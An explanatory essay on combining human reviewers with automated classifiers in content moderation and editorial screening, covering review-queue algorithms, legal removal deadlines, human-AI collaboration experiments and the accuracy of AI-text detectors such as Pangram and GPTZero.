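For example, suppose half of a site's flagged text posts and 95% of its flagged videos are harmful. People view both types for 5,000 periods, and a wrong decision causes one unit of harm per period. Without review, the system would be wrong about half of the text posts, so leaving one unreviewed causes 2,500 units of harm on average. It would remove every video and be wrong about 5% of them, so leaving a video unreviewed causes 250 units on average. The algorithm multiplies these averages by a weight, which is one divided by the square root of the number of types times the longest lifetime, or 1/√(2 × 5,000) = 0.01. The system therefore accepts another text post for review only when 25 or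 fewer are waiting, and another video only when two or fewer are waiting.

The mathematics also shows why sending everything to people can fail. Suppose one post arrives in each period, and a reviewer finishes one every two periods on average. The queue keeps growing, and eventually each post's audience has gone by the time the reviewer reaches it. From then on, the site pays for reviews that come too late to matter, and the provisional decisions do as much harm as they would with no reviewers.

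Lykouris and Weng compare each method with an idealised system with the same number of reviewers but no waiting. If users view posts for four times as long, the extra harm from using only software or sending everything to reviewers can be four times as great, while the guaranteed limit on extra harm from their algorithm only about doubles. In simulations where staffing repeatedly dropped from nine reviewers to two, the algorithm stayed close to the ideal and beat a method that adjusted to expected arrivals and staffing but ignored the actual queue length.

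The problem is harder when the system has to learn which types of post are harmful, because it learns only from posts that people review. In one simulation, 95% of videos were harmful, but text posts filled the queue and always came first. Reviewers never saw a video, so the system never learned that most videos were harmful and left them all up. Lykouris and Weng reserve one place at the front of the queue for a post of a type the system has too little data on, which is a more targeted version of reviewing a random sample.

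All of these results assume, like the earlier queueing model, that reviewers never make mistakes. In Park and colleagues' experiment, people acting as moderators on a fictional news site judged comments correctly only about 75% to 80% of the time. A reviewer with that accuracy shouldn't check the videos in the example, because the reviewer would be wrong at least 20% of the time, while removing every video would be wrong 5% of the time. Automation bias can instead lead reviewers to accept the system's mistakes. If they overturn only half of its wrong decisions, each review prevents at most half of the harm that the algorithm predicts it will prevent. To use the algorithm well, a site would first have to measure how often its reviewers correct mistakes and how often they introduce them.

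### How much platforms leave to people

Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers and 60 billion posts a month in the second quarter of 2023, according to figures that Lykouris and Weng cite. That is four million posts a month for each reviewer. A reviewer working 160 hours a month would have about a seventh of a second per post, so software has to choose the small fraction that reviewers see.

Park and colleagues cite X's 2024 transparency report, in which human moderators were involved in 99.75% of more than two million removals for hate speech. Software alone handled the other 0.25%, or roughly 5,000 posts. The high human share doesn't show how independently moderators decided, because a moderator who confirms a flag in five seconds counts the same as one who reads the whole thread.

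The figures for both platforms are also from before Meta's recent shift towards language models.

X's users reported hate speech 66.9 million times, about 33 times for every post that X removed for it. Many people may have reported the same post, so the ratio doesn't show how many reports were wrong. But duplicates can use up review time. Makhijani and colleagues wrote in 2021 that two Facebook users who reported the same post at different times could create two review jobs. Merging duplicates would shorten the queue without raising the threshold or hurrying reviewers.

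Platforms often use appeals as evidence of accuracy, but a reversal rate is easy to misread. Suppose a site removes 1,000 posts and 100 of those removals are wrong. Fifty people appeal, and the site correctly restores 30 posts. It could report that it reversed 60% of appeals or 3% of removals, although 10% of the removals were wrong. Making appeals harder to file would lower the 3% figure without reducing the number of wrongful removals.

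Appeals also create a second queue. The post usually stays down while its author waits, so a correct reversal, like a correct first review, can come too late to matter.

### Legal deadlines

Platforms often set their own limits on how long a review may take. The law sets other deadlines, which usually start when someone sends the platform a notice or an order, regardless of when the classifier flagged the post.

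The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, covers intimate images shared without the subject's consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Under the EU's terrorist content regulation, which has applied to platforms since June 2022, a platform generally has one hour to remove or block a post after it receives an order from a national authority.

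The team of four could meet the 48-hour deadline with its ordinary queue, as long as it kept up. If a provisional verdict added 30 seconds to each review, the backlog would reach two days' work after about ten days, and requests would start to miss the deadline. The team could not reliably meet the one-hour limit with a single six-hour shift. Even with someone always on duty and an average wait of 23 minutes, about 7% of items would take more than an hour. Legal orders therefore need a separate queue that someone checks at all hours.

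The two deadlines also leave different amounts of judgement to the reviewer. Under the EU regulation, an authority has already decided that the post is terrorist content, so the platform mostly has to find and remove it. The US law requires the platform to decide for itself whether the request is valid, and a moderator with hundreds of requests and a classifier score beside each image could easily defer to the score.

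The Take It Down Act also exposes a platform to action by the Federal Trade Commission if it misses the 48-hour deadline for removing images, but protects it from liability for removing a lawful image in good faith. A platform short of reviewers therefore has good reason to remove first and check later. Someone whose lawful picture is removed may wait much longer than 48 hours for a review, because the Act sets no deadline for putting it back.

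## Whether the score should decide the clear cases alone

Selective automation saves reviewers' time by letting software decide the posts where the classifier is most confident. It improves decisions only if the classifier does better on those posts than people would.

### Comparing people with the score

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; updated August 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment designed around that comparison. The participants were American adults from an online research panel, not professional fact-checkers or moderators. They judged whether short statements based on Wikipedia were true, with help from an AI score *x*, the estimated probability that the statement was true. The researchers had calibrated the scores against known answers.

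The researchers wanted to know V(*x*), the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing the score *x*. Software that follows the score calls a statement true when *x* is above 0.5 and false when it is below, so its chance of being right is max{*x*, 1 − *x*}, the larger of the two numbers. At a score of 0.1, for example, it calls the statement false and is right 90% of the time. The software should decide wherever max{*x*, 1 − *x*} is higher than V(*x*), and people should decide the rest.

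Suppose 100 statements score 0.95 and another 100 score 0.55. People who see these scores correctly classify 86 of the statements that scored 0.95 and 63 of those that scored 0.55.

| Who decides | Correct at 0.95 | Correct at 0.55 | Correct out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, seeing the score | 86 | 63 | 149 |
| Software | 95 | 55 | 150 |
| Software at 0.95, people at 0.55 | 95 | 63 | 158 |

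People and software look equally good overall, but dividing the statements between them gives at least eight more correct answers than either achieves alone.

A person who used the score perfectly would do at least as well as the software on average, because they could accept its answer whenever they had no better evidence. If people get only 86 out of 100 cases right at a score of 0.95, they must be overruling the score too often.

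The researchers measured V(*x*) by having 1,501 people judge 30 statements each in July 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o produced the scores without internet access. Participants could search the web, earned more for accurate answers and saw the correct answer after each statement. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have achieved by following the score.

As in the invented example, the averages hid large differences. At a score of 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, while the score was no better than a coin toss. When the score was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people were less accurate than the software would have been. The best division was therefore to let the software decide those cases and have people decide the rest.

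### Five ways to divide the work

In September 2024, the researchers tested this division and four alternatives on 2,000 new participants, who judged eight statements under each arrangement. For statements the software decided, the researchers calculated its accuracy from the calibrated scores.

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Software decides confident cases, people decide the rest | The score | 74.9% |
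| Software decides confident cases, people decide the rest | No score | 74.7% |
| People decide everything | One of three score levels | 72.5% |
| People decide everything | The score | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | No score | 68.9% |

The best arrangement did 1.6 percentage points better than software alone and 2.6 points better than people who decided everything with the score. Once the software had decided the high-confidence cases, showing people the score for the remaining statements added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

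The score helped so little there because it was least informative for the remaining statements. In the middle of the range, it was close to chance. It was more informative near 0.33 and 0.69, but there the software did just as well without people.

Automation also saved time. When people decided every statement with the score, they spent about 45 seconds on each. When the software decided some of the statements, the average time people spent, counting all statements, fell to 20 seconds if they saw the score and 16 if they didn't. The version without scores took less time partly because the researchers had set it to automate slightly more cases.

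Participants who didn't see scores still knew what share of their statements were true. It was 65% for the full set and 57% for those left after automation. A moderation team that automates its clear cases would change its reviewers' queue in the same way, and should tell the reviewers the new base rate.

Reviewers' accuracy is also likely to fall, even if their judgement hasn't got worse. In the experiment, people who saw no scores tended to do better on statements where the AI's confidence was high, which suggests that those statements were easier for everyone. A moderator who is right on 85% of a full queue might be right on only 70% of the posts left after the classifier has decided the clear cases.

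If a site has people decide every case, the experiment supports showing them a score. Seeing the score raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%, and a display with three levels worked about as well. That display showed each level as its average score (24%, 57% or 81%), so the experiment didn't test colours or words such as "likely false".

A simple display like this exaggerates small differences between scores near its boundaries. A statement with a score of 0.39 appeared as 24%, while one with a score of 0.41 appeared as 57%. On Wikipedia, the orange flag nearly doubled the chance of a revert for edits close to its threshold, so a site that uses levels should choose the boundaries between them carefully.

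The researchers built a statistical model that combined the score with each participant's probability estimate, and it was right 75.3% of the time. That is barely better than letting software decide the cases it was confident about and people decide the rest. However, participants had seen the score before giving their estimates, so independent estimates, as in judgement-first review, might have added more.

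### Why people did worse than the score

Participants under-responded to the AI mainly because they were too sure of their own judgment. Of the statements they rated certainly false, 29% were true, and 16% of those they rated certainly true were false.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight people gave to each source of evidence on a log-odds scale. If the sources were independent, the correct weights would both be 1. Participants gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.8 and their own a weight of 1.6. Suppose true and false statements are equally common, the AI puts the chance that a statement is true at 80%, and the participant's own evidence alone would justify an estimate of 30%. The correct combined estimate is about 63%. With the estimated weights, the participant would answer about 44% and call the statement false.

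In the researchers' fuller model, correcting people's overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1, so telling them to trust the score more would address little of the problem. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found the reverse among radiologists, who mostly gave the AI too little weight. Moderators could resemble either group.

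People also spent less time on a statement when the AI was confident, about 40% less at a score of 1 than at a score of 0.5. This made their own evidence less accurate on statements that the AI confidently rated as false, but it had little effect on other statements.

A designer might try to correct for people's under-response to the scores by exaggerating them, such as by showing 75% as 100%. The researchers estimated that this would raise accuracy to 74.7% if people continued to take the numbers at face value. Once people learned what the inflated numbers meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the result with unexaggerated scores, because the exaggeration would have removed useful distinctions between scores.

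### What a better model changes

GPT-4o is now old, so the researchers estimated what would happen if the scores came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026. Sol scored 5,000 of the statements using web search. The researchers ran no new experiment with people, and instead assumed that people would be as accurate at each score as the first group of participants had been in 2024.

| On the same 5,000 statements | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
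|---|---|---|
| Software decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, seeing the score | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Software decides confident cases, people decide the rest with the score | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that people decide | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With GPT-4o, dividing the work raises accuracy by more than two points over software alone. With Sol, the gain is less than half a point, although people still decide roughly one statement in seven. Most of these statements have scores near the edge of the middle band, where people do only slightly better than the software. People would have to judge about 35 statements for each extra correct answer with Sol, compared with about 20 with GPT-4o. Making people decide everything would now reduce accuracy by more than three points.

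Even the small remaining gain from people may be an overestimate. GPT-4o couldn't search the web, so some of the statements it couldn't classify confidently were easy for a person with Google to check. Sol has already searched, so the statements it still can't classify confidently may be ones that a quick search can't settle. If so, people would do worse on them than the 2024 results suggest.

The estimate of Sol's accuracy has a different problem. When the researchers checked 20 of its apparent mistakes, the answer key was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that held for all its apparent mistakes, Sol would have made real errors on only about 5% of statements. Twenty is a small sample, but it shows how hard it is to measure a classifier's accuracy when its error rate is close to the answer key's.

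### Choosing the cases by their content

A classifier's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy on material unlike its training data. Lai and colleagues trained a toxicity model on Wikipedia comments, then ran it on Reddit comments. Only 58% of the comments it scored above 0.93 were toxic. A site that automatically removed all of those comments would have removed about two acceptable ones for every three toxic ones.

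Their alternative is conditional delegation, in which the model acts only on comments containing keywords the moderators have chosen. The researchers tested it with 240 crowdworkers, half working with Wikipedia comments and half with Reddit comments. Some used conditional delegation, while others wrote rules like AutoModerator's, which report every comment containing a chosen word. Each person had to create at least ten rules by searching for words and reading comments, without an answer key.

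On both sets of comments, conditional delegation was more precise than the model alone, meaning that a larger share of the reported comments were toxic. On Wikipedia comments, it also did better than the simpler word rules. For example, a rule that reports every comment containing "you" would be useless, but the model was good at telling personal attacks from ordinary uses of the word.

On Reddit comments, conditional delegation did no better than the simpler rules. Comments containing certain slurs were almost always toxic, so reporting all of them worked well without the model. Moderators who bring in a classifier from another community may therefore gain little over the word lists they already have.

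Some participants also saw a list of the words that most often influenced the model. They created rules faster but often copied words from the list. On Reddit comments, their combined rules were less precise than those of people who worked without the model. The list seems to have acted much like an early score, by suggesting an answer before people had checked the evidence. A mistake in a rule can do more damage than a single bad verdict, because the rule repeats it on every matching comment.

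The experiment provides less evidence about how many toxic comments the rules missed, because precision doesn't count them. The participants also spent only about ten minutes on the task. Experienced moderators would know their community's language and could test rules against their past decisions.

Conditional delegation and confidence thresholds could work together. A football forum might act automatically on confident scores but send every comment containing "kill" or "destroy" to a moderator, because its users write those words about opposing teams. Lai and colleagues recommend studying such combinations but didn't test one.

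### Do people and AI do better together?

Like the fact-checkers, people who use AI often fail to outperform it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did not outperform the better of the two working alone.

That average may be too pessimistic for people who can learn from their mistakes. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the same research and finds that most of the experiments neglected ways to help people learn, such as telling them the right answer afterwards. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better where participants received this feedback. When feedback came with explanations of the AI's advice, the combination tended to beat both the person and the AI working alone. When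 explanations came without feedback, it tended to do worse than the better of the two alone.

The reanalysis compares experiments that differed in other ways, so it can't show that feedback caused the improvement. Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' study saw the right answer after every statement and still overruled confident scores too often. Thirty or forty statements may not be enough to correct overconfidence, but moderators usually get much less feedback than that.

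A more recent paper, *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026), finds the same pattern in medicine. It reanalysed two studies of clinicians who judged chest X-rays or possible melanomas with and without AI. The data cover 8,723 judgements in six settings, such as X-rays with or without the patient's history. In all six, clinicians with AI scored higher than clinicians alone but lower than the AI alone. The improvement over clinicians alone was statistically clear in four.

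The scores in this reanalysis measure the quality of probability estimates, not the share of correct diagnoses. A probability estimate *p* scores 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 otherwise. For a patient who has the condition, an estimate of 80% scores 0.96 and an estimate of 60% scores 0.84, although both point to the right diagnosis. The AI may have scored higher partly because it expressed its uncertainty better. Some clinicians also judged the same case more than once, so their earlier answers may have influenced later ones.

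Software engineering provides a counterexample. Khosravi and Huo cite a coding benchmark designed for collaboration. AI agents alone solved 0.67% of its tasks, people alone solved 18.89%, and the two together solved 31.11%. People and AI can contribute different steps to a program, but a moderator and a classifier usually answer the same yes-or-no question, which leaves less room to combine their strengths.

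These averages don't show whether a site should leave every decision to software. In the fact-checking experiment, the assisted people and the AI had almost the same overall accuracy, but dividing the statements between them was more accurate than using either for all of them. The clinical reanalysis didn't test such a division, so clinicians might have been better than the AI on the images where it was least sure, even if the AI was better overall.

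A moderation team could run this comparison on its own posts. It already stores the classifier's scores, so it knows what the classifier would have decided. It would need some moderators to judge a random sample without seeing the scores, and it would need a reliable way to establish the right answers. It could then compare the classifier alone, moderators alone, and moderators who see the score, at each level of the score.

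### When a confident score should not decide

The rule for choosing which cases to automate works only if the scores are calibrated. Suppose a site's classifier gives 100 comments a score of 0.95, but only 70 of them break the rules because the classifier was trained on a different community. Automating these decisions would produce 30 mistakes, not the five expected from the score. If moderators would judge 80 of the comments correctly, they would make only 20 mistakes.

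A site can recalibrate the scores by checking a sample of posts and counting how many at each score break the rules. Automation makes it harder to keep recalibrating, because people no longer review the posts that software decides. The site therefore has to keep sending some of those posts to reviewers who can't see the scores. If reviewers checked 200 automated removals and found 10 mistakes, the true error rate would probably be between 3% and 9%. They would have to check many more to tell 3% from 5%.

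Agarwal and colleagues suggest recalibrating when the mix of cases changes slowly, but people trying to get past a classifier can change it much faster. None of the Wikipedia statements was written to fool GPT-4o, whereas spammers can reword a post until it scores low. Suppose a site publishes 10,000 low-scoring posts a day without review, and 100 of them break the rules. If spammers learn to send another 400 posts that score just as low, the share that breaks the rules rises from 1% to almost 5%. Reviewers wouldn't see the increase in their queue, because none of these posts enters it.

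Instant automated decisions can make a classifier easier to evade, since authors can submit different versions and see which one stays up. Tools that warn people while they are typing let them test their wording even faster. Regular checks on unflagged posts would help a site spot the evasion, but only after some spam had reached readers.

Contested rules cause a different problem, because max{*x*, 1 − *x*} depends on what counts as a right answer. The fact-checking statements had an answer key, but the researchers still disagreed with it on 3 of 50 statements and couldn't settle another 3. A forum's rules leave more room for argument. Suppose a classifier learns from labellers who would remove 95% of a certain kind of joke, but the forum's own moderators would remove only 60%. The score of 0.95 accurately predicts what the labellers would do, but automating the decision would impose their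 standards on the forum.

Agarwal and colleagues used politically neutral statements, so participants had little reason to prefer one answer. On a heated political claim, people might resist a correct score because they dislike its answer, which would strengthen the case for automation. But they might disagree just as strongly about which answer is correct, and then no score could be calibrated to everyone's satisfaction.

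The rule also treats every mistake as equally harmful. Suppose wrongly removing an acceptable post does four times as much harm as leaving up a violation. Of 100 posts that score 0.75, 75 break the rules and 25 don't.

| Decision on the 100 posts | Violations left up | Acceptable posts removed | Correct verdicts | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software removes them all | 0 | 25 | 75 | 100 |
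| Software leaves them all up | 75 | 0 | 25 | 75 |
| People decide | 25 | 5 | 70 | 45 |

People are less accurate than software that removes everything, but their mistakes do less than half as much harm. More generally, if a wrongful removal is *k* times as harmful as a missed violation, software should remove a post only when its score, *x*, is above *k*/(*k* + 1), which is 0.8 in this example. The software should decide alone only when its expected harm, the smaller of *x* and *k*(1 − *x*), is less than the average harm from people's mistakes at that score. A magazine that rejects stories automatically based on a detector's score would need a similar calculation.

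A low overall error rate can hide harm to one group. Suppose software removes 1,000 posts and 50 of the removals are mistakes. 900 of the posts are in standard English, and the software is wrong about 18 of them, or 2%. The other 100 are in a dialect that was rare in its training data, and it is wrong about 32 of them, or 32%. The scores can be calibrated across all 1,000 posts and still be badly wrong for people who write in that dialect.

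A site can look for this by checking calibration separately for each group, if it knows which posts belong to which group and has enough of them. Moderators could also use conditional delegation to keep posts containing some of the dialect's common words from being decided automatically. Lai and colleagues warn that giving moderators this choice could reduce a model's bias but also introduce their own. Posts in the dialect would then wait in the queue while others got an instant decision, and the moderators who read them might not understand the dialect either.

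## AI-text detectors in editorial decisions

A moderator who doesn't understand a dialect can ask someone who speaks it, but an editor who wants to know whether a person wrote a story can usually ask only the author. A dishonest author will give the same answer as an honest one.

A moderator can often check a toxicity flag by reading the whole comment, but an editor can't confirm whether a person or a machine wrote a story by rereading it, because either could have written the same sentences. The detector's score may be the only evidence, and human review can then mean rereading the story for signs that fit the score.

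In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, the computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch says that the word "delve", frequent em dashes and ideas grouped in threes can all trigger an AI-text detector. Plenty of human writers have these habits too. An editor who sees a high score and then notices the em dashes may take them as confirmation. But the detector may already have counted them, so the editor would be using the same evidence twice.

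### How well people detect AI text unaided

Without a detector, most people do little better than guessing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether AI had written people's descriptions of themselves and were right 50–52% of the time. In other research it cites, training raised accuracy only to about 55%, even though the text came from GPT-3, a model from 2020. But people who used language models for writing every day identified AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to the cues that gave it away.

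Practice probably helps most when people find out that they were wrong. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers tried to tell human texts from AI texts. Those who received feedback improved, while those without it made most of their mistakes when they felt most confident. Editors rarely learn for certain who wrote a rejected story. In *Confidence without consensus?*, reviewers couldn't reliably tell AI-written urology abstracts from human ones, and their confidence didn't indicate accuracy either. They had the most trouble with abstracts by Claude, Anthropic's model.

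University admissions officers seem to do somewhat better. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) had five officers from an American master's programme each rate up to 100 application essays for signs of AI. Given a random pair of essays, one AI-written and one human-written, the officers' ratings would put the AI-written one higher about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

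GPTZero, a commercial detector, classed about half of the essays as AI-written. Officers thought some essays were more likely AI than human, and GPTZero classed about a third of these as human. Some of that third may have been AI text that GPTZero missed. It probably classed few human essays as AI-written, because it flagged almost no essays from the years before ChatGPT.

These results help the case for detectors, because an editor who stops using one will still suspect some authors of using AI and may be wrong more often.

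### Whether suspicion changes the verdict on quality

Isley and colleagues also found signs that suspicion affects decisions. The programme banned AI in applications but didn't screen essays with a detector. Even so, in the 2023 and 2024 admissions cycles, each AI-written essay lowered an applicant's chance of admission by an estimated 1.5 percentage points, after adjusting for about 400 pieces of information on each applicant. When the researchers also adjusted for writing quality, the penalty rose to 2.6 points per essay, or about 6 points for a typical applicant who used AI. AI had tended to improve the essays, which hid part of the penalty.

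In the rating exercise, officers gave markedly lower marks to essays they thought were "very likely" AI-written. These essays also scored lower on an automated measure of quality, but the gap was smaller. Officers' suspicion was still associated with lower marks after the researchers adjusted for quality and for whether GPTZero had classified the essay as AI-written. Officers may therefore mark down a wrongly suspected applicant about as much as a rightly suspected one.

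Causation could also run the other way. The same officers rated quality and authorship, so they may have suspected essays because they found them dull. An experiment can avoid this by assigning labels at random, as *Know Your Author* (2026) did with short fiction. Stories labelled "human" received an average rating of 4.72, those labelled "AI" 4.52 and those with no label 4.37. None of the differences was statistically reliable. The study had roughly 250 readers in three groups, so it could easily have missed a modest penalty for the "AI" label. Its readers also had no rule against AI to enforce, and editors who have one may react more strongly.

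Neither study showed people a detector's score. *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing* argues that a single percentage can change how a teacher reads a student's paper, a risk that tests of detector accuracy don't measure.

*Towards an Understanding and Explanation for Mixed-Initiative Artificial Scientific Text Detection* (2023) suggests that the form of the advice matters. Twelve participants judged scientific passages under three conditions. They did worst when they relied on the verdicts of several detection models, and when the models disagreed, most participants went with the majority or picked at random. They did best with a system that let them explore the features behind each verdict, about 7% better than when they seem to have worked unaided. The sample was tiny and the detectors are now old. Few editors could get this kind of help from Pangram, a detector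 popular with publishers. According to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*, Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, calls it essentially a black box that can't explain in detail why it flagged a text.

### Who screens, and how

LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold for machine-written text. It first did this with new users' posts, then extended it to established users in March 2026, after its moderators had spent a few months looking at what came through the detection system. The moderators said they would also lower the threshold.

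LessWrong lets established users publish a model's text if they put it in a labelled block, and doesn't require them to label light editing. If a model rewrites several sentences in a row or adds a paragraph, the result counts as the model's output. The moderators also allow a direct translation of something the author wrote in another language, which they say doesn't usually trigger the detector.

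Before the new rules took effect, a commenter searched the forum's public list of rejections and estimated that moderators had applied the machine-writing rule by hand about 12 times in six months. Software had made the vast majority of these rejections. The count was rough and doesn't show how many rejections were right. In the automated cases, the score can't have biased a moderator's reading, because the software rejected the post without waiting for a moderator to read it. But any mistake the classifier made stood unless somebody noticed it.

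The same commenter thought the forum should filter posts by their content, because a researcher might spend weeks guiding a model to a good result and readers would still dismiss the labelled post as rubbish. The commenter also suggested tuning the detector to find bad posts instead of machine-written ones. That detector would be harder to build, but moderators could check its flags by reading the posts. A moderator replied by inviting the commenter to look through the rejected posts and say whether the site would be better with unlabelled AI text.

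The science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld has the same problem with volume, but its editor, Neil Clarke, doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors. The magazine received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021. By February 2023 the number had doubled, and Clarke temporarily closed submissions. He told NPR that his own workload has risen by about 30%. He thinks some detectors could help overwhelmed editors who check the results, but he didn't explain how to check them, which is difficult when editors have only the manuscript.

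Large book publishers are more willing to use detectors. The Week's *Pangram* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that publishing houses have put strict AI clauses in contracts and rely on Pangram to vet manuscripts.

Journals and conferences have to worry about AI-written text in peer reviews as well as in papers. Current detectors tend to label a review as fully AI-generated even when a person wrote it with some help from AI. A conference that counted flagged reviews could therefore overestimate how many reviewers had broken its rules.

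### How accurate the detectors are

AI-text detectors vary a lot. Van Vlasselaer and colleagues (2026), in a study summarised by *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026), compared four of them on 160 academic papers of known origin, split into four groups of 40. The human papers were graduate theses from before ChatGPT. The researchers produced the fully AI-written papers with OpenAI's GPT-4o and its Deep Research tool. They made hybrid papers by combining human and AI sections, and "humanised" versions of these by prompting a model to make the AI sections sound more like a student's writing.

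| Type of paper | True AI share (average) | Turnitin | GPTZero | Copyleaks | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0% | 0% | 1.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Hybrid | 46.3% | 33.9% | 21.9% | 23.2% | 45.5% |
| Humanised hybrid | 44.8% | 35.3% | 21.2% | 23.4% | 43.6% |
| Fully AI | 100% | 0% | 14.3% | 14.0% | 85.7% |

Three of the four detectors would have let through nearly all of the fully AI-written papers. Turnitin marked some low-scoring papers with an asterisk instead of a number, and its averages leave these out. They include 19 of the 40 fully AI-written papers, and the other 21 scored zero.

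NPR reports that Pangram was correct on 37 of the 40 hybrid papers and 37 of the 40 humanised ones. The study counted a score as correct if it fell within the range of true AI shares for the whole group, which was about 32% to 63% for the hybrids, so a score of 60% for a paper that was 35% AI would count as correct. Even so, Pangram's average score was within about a percentage point of the true average for both groups.

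In *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?*, the Authors Guild, which represents American writers, describes a simpler test. It submitted ten of its own articles from 2022 or earlier to five detectors. Pangram gave all ten a score of 0%. Originality.ai gave none more than 1%, and Grammarly none more than 9%. ZeroGPT's scores ranged from 5% to 76%, and Sidekicker.ai's from 71% to 100%. A magazine that rejected everything scoring above 50% would have rejected all ten articles if it used Sidekicker.ai, and four if it used ZeroGPT, including an obituary of Joan Didion.

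A detector can have a serious error rate and still get a perfect score on a small test. One that wrongly flagged a quarter of articles like these would have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the ten. A detector with a 7% false-positive rate would have a similar chance of flagging none of the 40 human theses. The Guild's articles had also been online for years, so a detector company could have used them as training examples of human writing, which would have made the test easier.

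Larger tests support the claim that the best detectors rarely flag human writing. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago audit, tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an open-source model. According to The Decoder, the audit used 1,992 human passages, from restaurant reviews to novels, and AI-written passages of the same kinds. Pangram performed almost flawlessly, while the others had important shortcomings. Chicago Booth presents the results as evidence that detectors are viable and says the researchers developed a method to help institutions decide how to use them.

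These tests mostly used AI text that no one had tried to disguise. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on text that models wrote in the style of one of 99 authors. Pangram missed 10.1% of it and GPTZero missed 10.8%. The Decoder reports that the detectors missed 24% to 29% of the imitations of scientific writing, though they had caught nearly all of the plain AI text. Rewording can evade detection even more often. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that detection fell below 4% when a tool or prompt made AI text sound more human. That study used 642 published abstracts and could not determine which of the recent originals already contained AI text.

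A detector can therefore perform well in tests and still mostly catch people who made no effort to avoid it.

### What "100% AI" means

In 2026 someone accused the essayist Freddie deBoer of using AI in a blog post from about a year earlier. deBoer writes in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* that the accuser had put a roughly 300-word section into Pangram, which labelled it 100% AI-written with high confidence. deBoer got the same result. But when he submitted the whole essay of about 5,000 words, including that section, Pangram labelled it 100% human, also with high confidence. When he split the flagged section into smaller pieces, Pangram labelled some of them 100% human too.

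Pangram's percentage is supposed to be the share of the text that a model wrote, though many people read "100% AI" as meaning that the result is certain. A separate label shows when confidence is high. This distinction makes deBoer's results harder to explain, because if a model had written the 300 words and he had written the rest, the whole essay should have scored about 6%.

He also added 71 words written by ChatGPT to 239 words that he had published in 2017. The AI share was 23%, but Pangram reported 100%. He made dozens of similar mixtures and never got an intermediate score, although Pangram gave intermediate scores to most of the hybrid papers in the academic comparison. Length may be the reason, because a detector can judge the many long stretches of a paper separately, while 310 words may be too few to divide. If so, the percentage could be informative for a dissertation but nearly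 meaningless for a short passage.

deBoer's evidence has limits. Readers have to take his word that he wrote the original essay, and he was looking for ways to make the detector fail, so his trials can't show how often it fails in ordinary use. They do show that an accuser can change the result by choosing which passage to submit.

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written 300-word passages, and its errors are independent. A human-written 5,000-word essay has about 16 such passages, so a critic who tests them all has a 15% chance of getting at least one false flag. Across an archive of 100 such essays, the critic should expect about 16 false flags. An editor who receives a screenshot of a flagged paragraph needs to know how many other paragraphs the sender tested.

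Detectors differ in what they report. GPTZero estimates the probability that a text is human-written, AI-written or mixed, then chooses the most likely category. Its "AI written" category includes text that a person wrote and a model rewrote, so an author who drafted every paragraph and had a chatbot polish them could receive that label and still honestly say that the work was theirs. The label would be correct by GPTZero's definition, but an editor couldn't tell from it whether the author had broken the magazine's rules.

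Even the amount of AI help is hard to judge. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) describes a study of 81 essays in which Turnitin may have overstated light use of AI and understated heavy use. A student who used AI to fix some grammar could look guiltier than one who submitted a chatbot's draft with a few changes.

### Whether accuracy can settle an accusation

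In October 2026, the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing, worth $13,000, for his story "The Blue Fighter". Soon afterwards, Vauhini Vara wrote in The Atlantic that the story had "all the personality of a chatbot" and that the AI-text detector Pangram had flagged almost all of it. Kundizeza says the story is "entirely my work".

The Commonwealth Short Story Prize had a similar dispute earlier in the year. Readers found that Pangram gave one winning story, Jamir Nazir's "The Serpent in the Grove", a score of 100%. The Authors Guild reports that the Commonwealth Foundation and Granta, which published the story, stood by it, though the foundation said it was reviewing its selection process.

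People who trust the flag have a strong argument if Pangram's figures are right. The Week reports the company's claim that it misidentifies AI use in only 1 of 24,000 cases. If that is the false-positive rate, a prize with 1,000 human-written entries would have about a 4% chance of at least one false flag, so coincidence would be an unlikely explanation for a flagged winner. At a false-positive rate of 1%, there would be ten false flags on average, and one of them could easily fall on a winner.

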